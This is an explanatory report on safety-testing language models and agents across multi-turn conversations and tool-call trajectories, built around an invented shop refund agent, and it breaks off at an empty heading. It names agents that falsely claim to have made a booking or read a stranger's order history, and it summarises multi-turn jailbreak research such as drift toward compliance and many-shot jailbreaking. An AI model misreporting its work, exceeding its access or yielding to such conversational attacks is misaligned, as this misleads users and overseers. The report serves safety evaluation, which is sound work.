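# Testing language models over many turns and steps: how the test space grows, and what step-level tests show about whole trajectories

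## Turns, steps and the two kinds of test

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Companies deploy these models as chatbots, which exchange messages with a person, and as agents, which also call tools, for example to search a database, run a program or send a payment. Developers and outside researchers test a model before release, and the simplest tests give it one prompt and score one response. In use, though, conversations contain many messages and agent runs contain many actions. Each response depends on everything before it, and the number of possible conversations and runs grows very fast with length. Evidence is needed to show how far good scores on single responses support claims about whole conversations and runs. The literature on this question uses its basic terms in several senses, so they need defining first.

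### How a chat model or an agent runs

By default, a deployed model keeps nothing of a conversation between one response and the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers who build on the company's Claude models normally send the full conversation with every request. So when a person sends a fourth message, the software around the model combines the standing instructions, the first three messages, the model's three replies and the new message into one text, which the model then continues. The model writes in tokens, units of a few characters, and draws each one from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same text can produce different replies.

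An agent adds an inner loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model outputs a message for the user. One user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new input begins with the whole previous input until the text gets too long for the model's context window (the most it can take in at once). Codex then replaces the accumulated text with a shorter stand-in and continues.

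A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, including any tool calls in between. A *step* is one action by an agent, usually a tool call, and its result. The *history* is everything in the model's context before its next response, including instructions, messages, its own replies and tool results. It can be shorter than the full record of a session, as it is after Codex condenses a long one. A *trajectory* is a whole conversation or agent run, and its *horizon* is the number of turns or steps in it.

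These definitions have a compact formal version. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, writes the history at turn t as

sₜ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ)

where each x is a message from the user and each a is a reply from the model. A *policy* π(a | s) then assigns a probability to every possible reply a, given the history s. The input to the policy is the full sequence, and the last message xₜ is only its final entry. For agents, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, nest the steps inside the turns: a user message, then a series of tool calls with their results, then a reply. They record two results for every call, the one the tool produced and the one that reached the agent, because an attacker may have altered it on the way.

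### A shop's refund agent

Much of what follows uses an invented example, in which an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Each customer message is one of 50 kinds (such as a request for money back, an order number or a complaint about the amount), and a conversation lasts up to 10 turns. The agent has 8 tools, which let it look up an order, check a customer's identity, read the shop's refund rules, track a parcel, pay a refund, issue store credit, send a confirmation, or pass the case to a member of staff. Each tool returns one of 5 kinds of result: what the agent asked for, an empty result, an incomplete one, a refusal or an error. The agent takes up to 20 steps in a trajectory.

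Those limits are part of the agent's *operating envelope*, meaning the tasks, users, tools and lengths the shop has approved it for. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers state the conditions in which a vehicle's system is designed to work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI systems in general, and observes that most assessments audit a system's general properties without considering any envelope. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) lists what an envelope should specify, including permitted actions, the conditions of human supervision, excluded cases, and the versions of the model and its tools. The versions matter because if the shop moves its agent to a newer model, its old test results are for a system it no longer runs.

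### The same message after different histories

Suppose a customer's last message is "Yes, go ahead." In one conversation, the agent has just offered a refund that the rules allow. In another, the customer failed an identity check two steps earlier and has ignored the failure. The agent should act differently in each case, but a test that contained only the last message could not distinguish them.

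The model's own earlier replies are part of its input, so they can also change what it produces later, even when the user's messages stay the same. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured this effect using recorded conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final response again. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, while 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed.

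Some of those reversals may be noise. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 selected edits to single replies three times each, with sampling randomness at its minimum, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. So they also ran a control on 40 selected conversations with one open model, Qwen3-14B, comparing the edited replay with an unedited one. The edited version scored about 0.36 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is too large to attribute to random variation between replays, though it comes from one model and a small, selected set. Across all the models and tasks, the average gain was only about 0.03, because the edit helped in some conversations and harmed others.

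### Who wrote the history

A tester can study what a model does at turn eight without rerunning turns one to seven each time, by fixing the opening part of the trajectory, called the *prefix*, and letting the model continue from there. The prefix includes replies or actions on the model's side. If the model under test wrote them, the prefix is *on-policy*. If another model, a person or a script wrote them, it is *off-policy*. The usual interfaces allow off-policy prefixes. Anthropic, for example, notes that developers can write Claude's earlier messages themselves.

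The two kinds of history can give different results, and researchers disagree about which to use. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, argue that a prewritten dialogue cannot show how an agent performs under its own policy. If the agent would have made a mistake at turn two, the dialogue includes neither that mistake nor the agent's attempt to recover. They therefore have a second language model play the user, while the agent under test writes its whole side of the conversation. However, the simulated user invented facts or strayed from its instructions in roughly 8% of trajectories.

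*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, partly because of such errors. It uses 109 conversations in which people played both customer and agent, cuts them before each of the agent's tool calls, and has the model supply the call. Because the history is fixed, every model faces the same situation and its call can be compared with a reference answer. But one model, Llama 3.1 405B, seemed to do better as the conversations got longer. Alkhouli and colleagues suspect this is an artefact, because the correct human-written turns may have served as worked examples. A deployed agent has only its own earlier turns, good or bad. *CONFETTI* also describes a compromise in which the tester fixes the user's messages in advance and the model writes its own replies. However, the script is written for one path, so a model that takes a different but equally good one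 loses marks.

An off-policy prefix can also make a test harder than ordinary use. Anthropic has tested its models on real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had with older Claude models, some of which had responded badly. The newer model had to continue these conversations from partway through. Anthropic says the result measures how well the model recovers from a poor start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning.

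With recent models, a history may hold the model's written reasoning as well as its visible replies, and developers send that reasoning back in encrypted form with each request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's newest models return an error if anything before a piece of reasoning has changed, unless the developer agrees to have the reasoning removed. So if a tester alters one tool result in the middle of a genuine run of the refund agent, the reasoning after that result is lost, and the edited history differs from the original in more than the one result.

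### Step-level and trajectory-level tests

A *step-level test* scores one response or action, given some history. For example, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took 157 recorded agent runs in which ordinary tool use had led to a risk, cut each one at a decision point, and asked 20 models for only the next thought and action. A panel of three language models judged whether that action was safe. In one illustration, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the record mentions either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor.

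The fixed prefix allows precise comparisons because Shang and colleagues can change one feature of the situation and keep the rest nearly constant. When they removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 cases that had been safe became unsafe. They note that the method measures only the next decision, not how decisions compound over a full run.

A *trajectory-level test* runs a whole trajectory and scores all of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines one for a support agent facing a frustrated customer who wants a refund, which is close to the shop's case. At the end of the conversation, code checks that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A language model grades the tone and the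 clarity of the explanation. The check on the final state matters because an agent can write that it has made a booking when there is none in the database.

Some benchmarks score only the final state. In the agent benchmark τ-Bench, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes it, a run passes if it leaves the database in the same state as a reference solution would. This method suits tests of competence, but it can miss much that matters for safety. A refund agent that read a stranger's order history before issuing the correct payment would pass. In *ToolSandbox*, Lu and colleagues address this by letting the test's author name events that must not occur, and a single such event sets the score of the whole trajectory to zero.

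Papers use different terms for the two kinds of test, or define the same terms differently. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) makes a similar distinction between static evaluation, where the model's response does not affect later turns, and interactive tasks, where it does. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) classifies safety benchmarks as step-level or trajectory-level by whether their labels apply to single actions or complete runs. By that criterion, a set of old recordings with one verdict each is trajectory-level, even though no model under test carries out a run. In this report, a trajectory-level test requires such a run.

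### Three claims a tester may want to make

Take a failure to be a payment that the shop's refund rules forbid. The shop might want to say any of these things about its agent:

- **No trajectory in the envelope fails.** Evidence for this would be a proof or an exhaustive check that covers every possible trajectory, for instance a proof that the code of the payment tool rejects every forbidden payment, whatever the model outputs.
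- **At most a stated share of trajectories fail,** say one in a thousand. Evidence would be a random sample of whole on-policy trajectories, in the mix that real customers produce, large enough that the upper end of the statistical uncertainty lies below the stated share.
- **At most a stated share of steps fail.** Evidence would be a random sample of steps, each scored after the kind of history the agent meets in deployment, and again large enough to put the upper end of the uncertainty below the stated share.

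A single bad payment refutes the claim that no trajectory fails but is compatible with the other two claims. The claims about shares also depend on who the customers are. If one customer in ten thousand finds a sequence of messages that gets a forbidden refund, the share of failing trajectories is tiny, but it can grow if that customer posts the sequence online and others copy it. The claim that no trajectory fails would rule out even that first refund, which makes the claim valuable but also very hard to support.

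A step-level score measures how often a model fails at the decision points chosen for the test. In *AURA-Eval*, the leading models acted unsafely on 27 to 40% of the items where no safe way to carry out the request existed, and on 5 to 7% of those where one did. Shang and colleagues chose the decision points because they were dangerous and then edited many of the histories, so neither range estimates how often a deployed agent's steps go wrong. Their method is a sensible way to compare models and find weaknesses, but the shop would still need to know how often its own agent reaches such a point, and with what history.

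## How many histories a test plan would have to cover

The shop would have to test every possible history to know how its agent acts after each one, and this soon becomes impossible as histories get longer. Any practical plan therefore has to skip most histories, and each way of choosing which ones to skip depends on an assumption about the agent.

### The count

The customer's first message is one of 50 kinds. Any kind can follow it, so there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 sequences of two messages, and each of these can again continue in 50 ways. With b kinds of input per turn and T turns, the number of sequences is

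b × b × … × b (T times) = bᵀ

For ten turns this gives 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Including all shorter conversations adds only about 2%.

At each step, the agent uses one of 8 tools and gets back one of 5 kinds of result. That makes 8 × 5 = 40 possibilities per step, and 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible sequences of 20 steps. A full trajectory also includes messages, and multiplying the number of step sequences by the number of message sequences gives about 10⁴⁹. There are also about ten million ways to spread 20 steps over ten turns, which brings the total to nearly 10⁵⁶.

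Suppose the shop can run a million tests a day. Looking only at messages, it could test every four-turn conversation in about six days and every five-turn one in ten months. Six turns would take 43 years, and ten would take about 270 million. More money barely helps, because covering one more turn in the same time takes 50 times the budget.

Benchmarks of hostile conversations have the same problem. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, describe a hypothetical benchmark with 20 attack sequences of five messages each. If any of the 100 messages can go in any of the five positions, there are up to 100⁵ (ten billion) possible sequences, and the benchmark tests only 20 of them. Wang and colleagues therefore draw conversations at random, which works because the error of a random sample does not depend on the size of the space. Testers can't check every trajectory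 to show that none fails, but they can estimate the share that fail.

### What the count leaves out and what it exaggerates

A "kind" of message covers a huge number of actual messages. Customers asking for a refund might write politely, in slang, or with half the words misspelt. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) give an example in their paper on *STELLAR*, a testing tool from BMW and the Technical University of Munich. If a tester describes a hostile prompt by eight features, such as topic, style of persuasion and share of misspellings, and allows five values for each, there are more than 390,000 variants. At five seconds per test, trying each one once would take over 20 days.

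Testing each history once may not be enough either. The model draws its words at random, so a history that leads to a forbidden payment one time in a hundred has a 99% chance of passing a single test. Conditions outside the conversation also change. The shop may revise its refund rules, or a parcel may arrive, between two otherwise identical conversations.

In other ways the count is much too high. It includes conversations in which a customer sends ten order numbers in a row, and it treats two conversations as different even if they differ only in whether the customer said thanks at turn three or turn four. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write a model's risk as a weighted sum over types of user, conversations and outputs. Each term is the product of the probability of that type of user, the probability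 that the user has that conversation, the probability of the output and the harm the output would do. A bizarre conversation adds almost nothing to this sum because users are so unlikely to have it.

They also think computing it is infeasible in practice, because nobody knows the probabilities and the number of terms grows exponentially. Instead, they measure how much effort a user needs to reach a harmful output, using the length of the user's messages and their complexity, meaning how improbable they are under a language model. In one example, a plain two-message conversation was about four times as long as a prompt in cipher but scored as less complex (115 against 134, estimated with Llama 2). The plain conversation is more worrying because an ordinary person could have written it.

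Someone who searches for rare failures can still find them, however. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed multi-turn benchmarks with methods that choose new test messages based on the model's earlier responses. With a few thousand queries, the adaptive methods succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks, while the fixed benchmarks found few failures or none. A few thousand is a tiny fraction of 10¹⁷, so a hostile customer does not need to explore the whole space to find a weak spot.

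### Grouping histories into states

If many histories are equivalent, a tester can group them and test one from each group. The shop might describe a history by four facts: whether the identity check has passed, failed or not happened; whether the agent has found the order; whether the rules allow the refund, forbid it or haven't been read; and whether the agent has paid. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 states. Testing each of the 50 kinds of message in each state takes 1,800 tests. At a million tests a day, the shop could run each one more than 500 times daily.

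The assumption behind this saving is strong. Write f(h) for the state of a history h. The grouping is safe only if

π(a | h) = π(a | h′) whenever f(h) = f(h′)

for every response a. In words, once the tester knows the state, the rest of the history makes no difference to what the agent does. The experiment that replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" is a reason for doubt, since it changed many outcomes.

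Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tested a version of the assumption on data. They summarised an agent's past by the most sensitive data it had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states, which they sorted into five levels of risk. They then tried to predict the next state in 357 runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet. They were right 75.3% of the time using only the current state and 83.6% of the time using the last three, and a statistical test rejected the idea that the current state was enough. This hardly mattered for their monitor, which warns of coming violations, because a version with a longer memory caught exactly the same share. A shop that used such a model to decide which histories to skip would have more reason to worry, because it would never test the differences between histories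 that the state doesn't record.

Testers can also derive the states from recorded runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, label every message or tool call with a type and then merge all histories that end in the same type. If a coding agent searches, edits and searches again, the two searches become one state. This method reduced each of twelve public datasets of agent runs to between 7 and 43 states. On a customer-service benchmark, a single diagram built from the runs of four models could replay the runs of all four, which suggests that the states mostly reflect the tools and tasks. For the refund agent, the method would assign the same state to an order lookup after a passed identity check and an order lookup after a failed one.

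There is a problem with rare events as well. Cho and colleagues prove that if r different transitions between states exist, and each occurs in at least a share p of runs, then

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough to see all of them, except with probability δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, that comes to 693 runs. For transitions that occur in one run in ten thousand, the same formula gives about 69,000. The method also discards most transitions that appear only once, which makes for a cleaner diagram but could remove the one forbidden payment in the log.

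The state that matters may be inside the model. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe dialogue history as a "state transition operator". In their framework, STAR, each exchange moves the model from one internal state to another, and a boundary separates the states in which it refuses a harmful request from those in which it complies. Nobody can read this internal state directly, so STAR uses the visible history as a stand-in. They tested five models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and some that looked robust on isolated prompts soon complied with harmful requests in structured conversations. Measurements of internal activity showed a steady drift away from features linked to refusal, along with some abrupt jumps.

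If that picture is right, two of the shop's histories can match on all four facts and still leave the model at different distances from the boundary. STAR supports the idea that history affects the model through some kind of state, but it doesn't list the states to test, and Li and colleagues treat the internal state as a tool of analysis. The 36-state table would be a good way to plan tests, but it wouldn't justify claiming that the untested histories are safe.

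### Covering every combination of a few turns

Software engineers meet the same explosion when a program has many settings. Their usual answer is to cover every combination of a few settings, instead of every combination of all of them. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight full configurations, but four of them contain every pair. Each protocol in this grid stands for one test, on the operating system of its row and the processor of its column:

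| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| **Windows** | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| **Linux** | IPv6 | IPv4 |

Such a set of tests is a *covering array*, and covering all combinations of t factors is *t-way testing*. The method relies on failures involving only a few factors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of them and that nearly all involved at most six. According to The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*, two interacting variables triggered 70 to 95% of the failures. If no failure needs more than t factors, a t-way array will trigger every failure. NIST therefore describes four-way to six-way testing as "effectively exhaustive", adding "within reason".

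For the refund agent, each of the ten turns can be a factor with 50 values. Any two turns have 50² = 2,500 possible pairs of messages, and one conversation contains only one of these, so covering every pair takes at least 2,500 conversations. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 50³ for triples, and so on:

| Combinations covered | Minimum number of conversations | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|
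| Every pair of turns | 2,500 | 4 minutes |
| Every three turns | 125,000 | 3 hours |
| Every four turns | 6.25 million | 6 days |
| Every six turns | 15.6 billion | 43 years |
| All ten turns | about 10¹⁷ | 270 million years |

Real arrays are larger than these minimums. According to NIST, the number of tests needed for t-way coverage grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n factors with v values each. Hundreds of factors are therefore manageable, but NIST advises keeping the number of values per factor below about 10. With 10 kinds of message instead of 50, the minimum for six-way coverage would fall to a million tests, which would take one day. The shop would then have to assume that the kinds it had merged affect the agent in the same way, which is the same assumption as the one about states.

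The tester also does not control everything in a trajectory. A scripted customer can send any message, and a simulated tool can return any result, but the agent chooses its own tool calls. To cover combinations of calls, the tester would have to write them into an off-policy history. Covering only the results is much easier. With five kinds of result, six-way coverage of 20 results needs at least 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, though some runs will end before step 20 and leave combinations out.

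Failures often depend on the order of two events rather than their exact positions. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* notes that failure reports commonly include descriptions like "failure occurred when A if B is already connected", which apply however many events came between the two. A *sequence covering array* is a set of tests that together contain every possible order of any t events, with other events allowed between them. For instance, six devices can be connected in 720 orders, but ten tests are enough to contain every order of any three. For 50 events, NIST lists an array of 34 tests for three-event orders and one of 214 for four-event orders.

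Those small numbers do not apply to the refund agent, because every test in such an array contains all 50 events and a conversation has only ten turns. There are 117,600 ordered triples of different message kinds (50 × 49 × 48), and a ten-turn conversation contains at most 120 of them, so the shop would need at least 980 conversations to cover them all. That is still far below the 125,000 it would need if exact positions mattered.

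The two reductions can also be combined. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) generate t-way sequences from a diagram of the system's states and the events that lead from one to the next. A tester can use the diagram to leave out orders that cannot happen, such as a confirmation before any payment. Later work at NIST has added finer measures. In *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025) distinguish combinations of inputs that directly follow one another from those with gaps between them.

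### Do language models fail because of a few factors?

The pattern in ordinary software has an explanation that may not apply to a neural network. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, reproduce the pattern with a model based partly on the branch conditions in code, such as "if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2". A fault in the code behind that condition is triggered only when both parts of the condition are true. The refund agent's payment tool has conditions like this, but the language model does not, and anything in its history can affect its next response. Burden and colleagues mention one known failure that seems to break the pattern, many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of simple inputs causes a failure that a few of them would not.

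Researchers have been adapting combinatorial testing to neural networks for some years. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that tracks combinations of active neurons, which takes a lot of computation in large models, and another that covers combinations of objects in an image. *TestifAI* (2026) states the assumption these methods share with combinatorial testing, that most failures come from interactions among a few changes to the input.

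Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested something close to that assumption. They asked four small open models 1,500 questions about images, each in 400 damaged versions. Every version combined one of five kinds of image damage with one of five kinds of typing error, each at one of four strengths. Testing all 400 let them see what a smaller set of tests would have missed. The two Qwen models each answered some questions correctly when the input was clean, when only the image was damaged, and when only the text was damaged. They got 26 to 29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination of image and text damage.

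A pairwise covering array of 25 tests found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Testing 25 random combinations found about 43%, and testing the strongest damage first found 65 to 68%. Test orders learned from earlier failures found the most, at 80 to 81%, and it made little difference whether those failures came from the same model or from others. When Wan and Wang repeated the failing tests, about 90% failed again, so few of the failures were due to chance.

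The array contained every pair of values, so it would have caught any failure that two values were enough to cause. The failures it missed must have depended on three or four. That is within NIST's limit of six, but the number depends on how the tester divides up the input. Wan and Wang count the kind and the strength of damage as separate factors. If each damaged image were one factor and each damaged question another, all of these failures would involve two factors, and covering every pair would mean running all 400 tests. In a conversation, a tester would likewise have to decide whether a turn is one factor or splits into topic, tone and wording before saying that a failure involves few factors.

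Sorokin and colleagues also included a four-way method when they compared ways of testing six models for safety and two navigation assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW. It found about as many failures as random testing. Their own tool, which creates new tests from the ones that came closest to failure, found 2.5 times as many as the existing methods on average. Counting failures favours a method that keeps testing one weak area, so this result does not show that four-way coverage misses more types of failure. It does suggest that a fixed amount of testing finds more failures when earlier results guide it.

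Both studies used single requests. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues applied a sequence covering array to a language model in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, but the events it ordered were the four answer options of a multiple-choice question. Six orderings represented all 24, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, sometimes changed its answer in half or more of them. It is not yet known whether failures late in a conversation usually depend on two or three earlier turns or on thirty.

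Current coverage measures for agents are mostly simpler. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five. The most basic is the share of available tools that the tests use at least once, and the refund agent could score 100% on it in a single run of eight calls. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) has a language model list the multi-step workflows that a set of tools allows and work out how each might end badly. This produces realistic sequences of varying length but doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

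Even the ordinary code around the model, where the few-factor pattern should hold, often goes untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the branches in agent software that depend on a language model's output. Existing tests exercised every outcome for half of the branches that enforce a policy, and for 21.71% of those that depend on the context an agent has built up. The shop could improve on that with little effort, since t-way testing was designed for this kind of code.

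### Capping or resetting the history

The shop can also shrink the test space by ending every conversation after three turns, as some companies have done with deployed chatbots. That leaves 50³ = 125,000 sequences of messages, fewer by a factor of 50⁷, or nearly 800 billion. At a million tests a day, the shop could run them all in three hours.

The cap does not limit the agent's steps, however. If the agent can take 20 steps, there are still 10³² possible sequences of tool calls and results. A limit of six steps reduces this to 40⁶, or about 4 billion, which would take eleven years to test. A limit of three reduces it to 64,000.

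If the shop enforces the limit by deleting all but the last three turns of a continuing conversation, the model's replies in those turns may still reflect the deleted ones. For example, an agent might wrongly agree to a refund at turn one and write "as agreed, I will refund the full amount" at turn three. At turn five, it would read that promise without the exchange that led to it. Starting a new conversation with an empty history avoids this, provided that no summary or memory carries over.

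Even then, the effects of one conversation can last into the next. A payment made in the first conversation still stands in the second, and Dhodapkar and Pishori make a violation permanent in their model because nobody can unsend an email. A customer limited to three turns per conversation can open four conversations and ask for part of the money in each. The shop could allow for this by starting its tests from each of the 36 states in its table. That makes 36 × 125,000 = 4.5 million sequences of messages, or less than five days of testing. This plan assumes that only the four recorded facts can carry over from one conversation to the next.

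A cap on turns makes the system less useful, because some customers need more than three turns to explain what went wrong. Even with a cap, single responses are not a good guide to the whole conversation. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), each dialogue contains just three connected requests, and the best of nine models resolved 69.6% of the requests but completed only 39.8% of the dialogues.

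## What per-step results prove about a whole trajectory

If each request in *ToolTurns* had the same chance of success whatever happened to the others, the best model would have completed 0.696³, or 33.7%, of its three-request dialogues. It actually completed 39.8%. The estimate is fairly close, and a tester might hope to calculate the safety of a whole trajectory from single steps in the same way. That works for failures that a tester can locate at one step, such as a forbidden payment, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook. (Some harms appear only when several acceptable-looking steps combine, and they need other methods.)

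### Multiplying and adding failure rates

Suppose the refund agent takes T steps, and let qₜ be its per-step failure rate at step t, meaning the probability that this step fails given that no earlier one has. The agent gets through step 1 with probability 1 − q₁. Of the trajectories that get that far, a share 1 − q₂ also get through step 2, and so on. The probability of a trajectory with no failures is therefore

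P(no failure) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_T)

This *product rule* doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each qₜ already takes the earlier steps into account. If the rate is the same at every step, the product becomes (1 − q)ᵀ. An agent that is safe 95% of the time at each step then has these chances of getting through a whole trajectory:

| Steps | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
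| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

It takes an experiment to find out whether the rate stays constant. If it does, the shop can work backwards from its target. If at most one 20-step trajectory in a thousand may fail, then at most about one step in 20,000 may fail.

The *union bound* uses addition instead:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(step 1 fails) + P(step 2 fails) + … + P(step T fails)

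Each term in the sum is the overall probability that its step fails, whatever happened earlier. The sum counts a trajectory with two failures twice, so it can be too high but never too low. With 20 steps and a failure rate of one in 20,000 per step, it gives one in a thousand, almost the same as the product rule. With 20 steps and a failure rate of 5% per step, it gives 100%, which is no use to the shop as an upper limit.

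The two formulas use different rates, and the share of all steps that fail is compatible with a wide range of trajectory failure rates. Suppose 5% of steps fail in trajectories of 20 steps. The share of trajectories that fail could be as low as 5%, if every step in those trajectories fails, or as high as 100%, if each trajectory contains exactly one failure. If failures were independent, it would be 64%. *ToolTurns* gives a smaller example. If completing a dialogue means resolving all three requests, a failure rate of 30.4% per request is compatible with anything from 30.4% to 91.2% of dialogues failing. The actual figure was 60.2%, a little below the 66.3% that independence would give, so the failures were somewhat clustered within dialogues.

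### The histories behind each rate

The product rule also depends on which histories the tester used to measure the rates. If f(h) is the probability that the agent's next step fails after history h, then qₜ is the average of f(h) over the histories the agent itself reaches at step t without an earlier failure. A step-level test averages f(h) over histories the tester chose, and the two averages can differ widely.

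Suppose the shop's staff write 10,000 histories, and the agent makes a forbidden payment after five of them. That is a rate of 0.05% per step, which the product rule turns into about 1% over 20 steps. But in real use, the agent sometimes gets an incomplete result from an order lookup and carries on as if it had found the order. The staff never make this mistake, so their histories don't contain it. If 2% of real histories at each step contain this mistake, and half of those lead to a forbidden payment, the real rate is just over 1% per step, and about 19% of 20-step trajectories fail. The error in the estimate comes from the rate, which the shop measured on histories unlike those in real use, and not from the product rule.

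The shop can avoid this error in two ways. It can measure the rates in on-policy histories with customers like its real ones. Or it can find a limit that holds after every possible history. If each step is safe with probability at least p whatever came before, a trajectory of T steps has no failures with probability at least pᵀ, even if a hostile customer chooses each message after reading the agent's last reply.

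A proof about ordinary code can sometimes establish such a worst-case limit, but sampling cannot, because a sample can miss the one history after which the agent almost always fails. If the payment tool's code rejects every forbidden payment, f(h) is zero for every history, so the chance of a forbidden payment is zero over any number of steps. This is the simplest case in which a result about single steps proves something about all trajectories.

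### Errors measured on an expert's histories

Researchers in imitation learning encountered the problem of borrowed histories years before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program (the learner) watches an expert, such as a person steering a car, and learns to choose the same actions. The usual method trains the learner on situations the expert encountered. Once the learner drives by itself, a small steering error takes it closer to the edge of the road, where it sees views the expert never saw. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, and their upper bound on how much worse the learner performs than the expert grows with the square of the number of steps.

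Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's in a share ε of the situations the expert meets. Until its first different action, the learner is in situations that the expert could also have reached, so over T steps the chance of any such difference is at most Tε. After that, it may be in unfamiliar situations, and nothing limits how badly it does. In the worst case, it fails at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of extra failures is therefore at most

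Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step and 20 steps, this is 0.4 failures per trajectory, compared with 0.02 if the errors added up.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, but it can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training, it always receives the correct previous item and makes an error with probability ε. In use, it receives its own last prediction, so one error leads to another. They give the expected number of mistakes as

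T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps and 6.4 in 40, so doubling the length more than triples the mistakes. Without compounding, there would be 0.2 mistakes in 20 steps and 0.4 in 40.

The argument about the first difference also lets a test on an expert's histories limit the chance of a forbidden payment. If the shop's staff never make forbidden payments, the agent cannot make one without first doing something the staff would not have done. The chance of a forbidden payment is then at most Tε, which grows only linearly with T. But ε has to count every difference from the staff's actions, including harmless ones such as tracking a parcel before reading the refund rules. An agent can differ like this in most conversations, and then the limit is useless. If the shop counts only forbidden payments, it gets a much smaller rate,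 but the argument no longer works, because a harmless difference can still take the agent into a history that no test covered.

Measuring the learner's errors in the situations it reaches by itself gives a better bound. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most

u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trajectory, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. For the refund agent, asking for an order number twice wastes one step, while recording the wrong customer's identity could spoil everything that follows.

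They propose a training method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in those situations. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains on all the situations labelled so far. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

The same mismatch appears in language-model agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared numerical representations of trajectories from weaker "student" models and stronger "expert" models working on software bugs, and found that the students' histories moved further from the experts' as the runs went on. They then let a student start each run, switched to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns, and trained the student on the expert's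 part of the successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this improved on copying whole expert runs by a relative 14% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on runs that each mixed turns by a student and a teacher, with the teacher supplying the right action at every turn. The models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the strongest alternative training method. That method also used the student's own histories, so the margins don't measure how much those histories matter.

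Both studies are about training, but the widening gap that Lauffer and colleagues measured also matters for testing. A test that places an agent in an expert's history looks less like the agent's own situation with each step. The refund agent's score at step 15 of a staff-written conversation could therefore be a poor predictor of what it does at step 15 of a conversation it has handled from the start.

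### Carrying results from single requests to conversations

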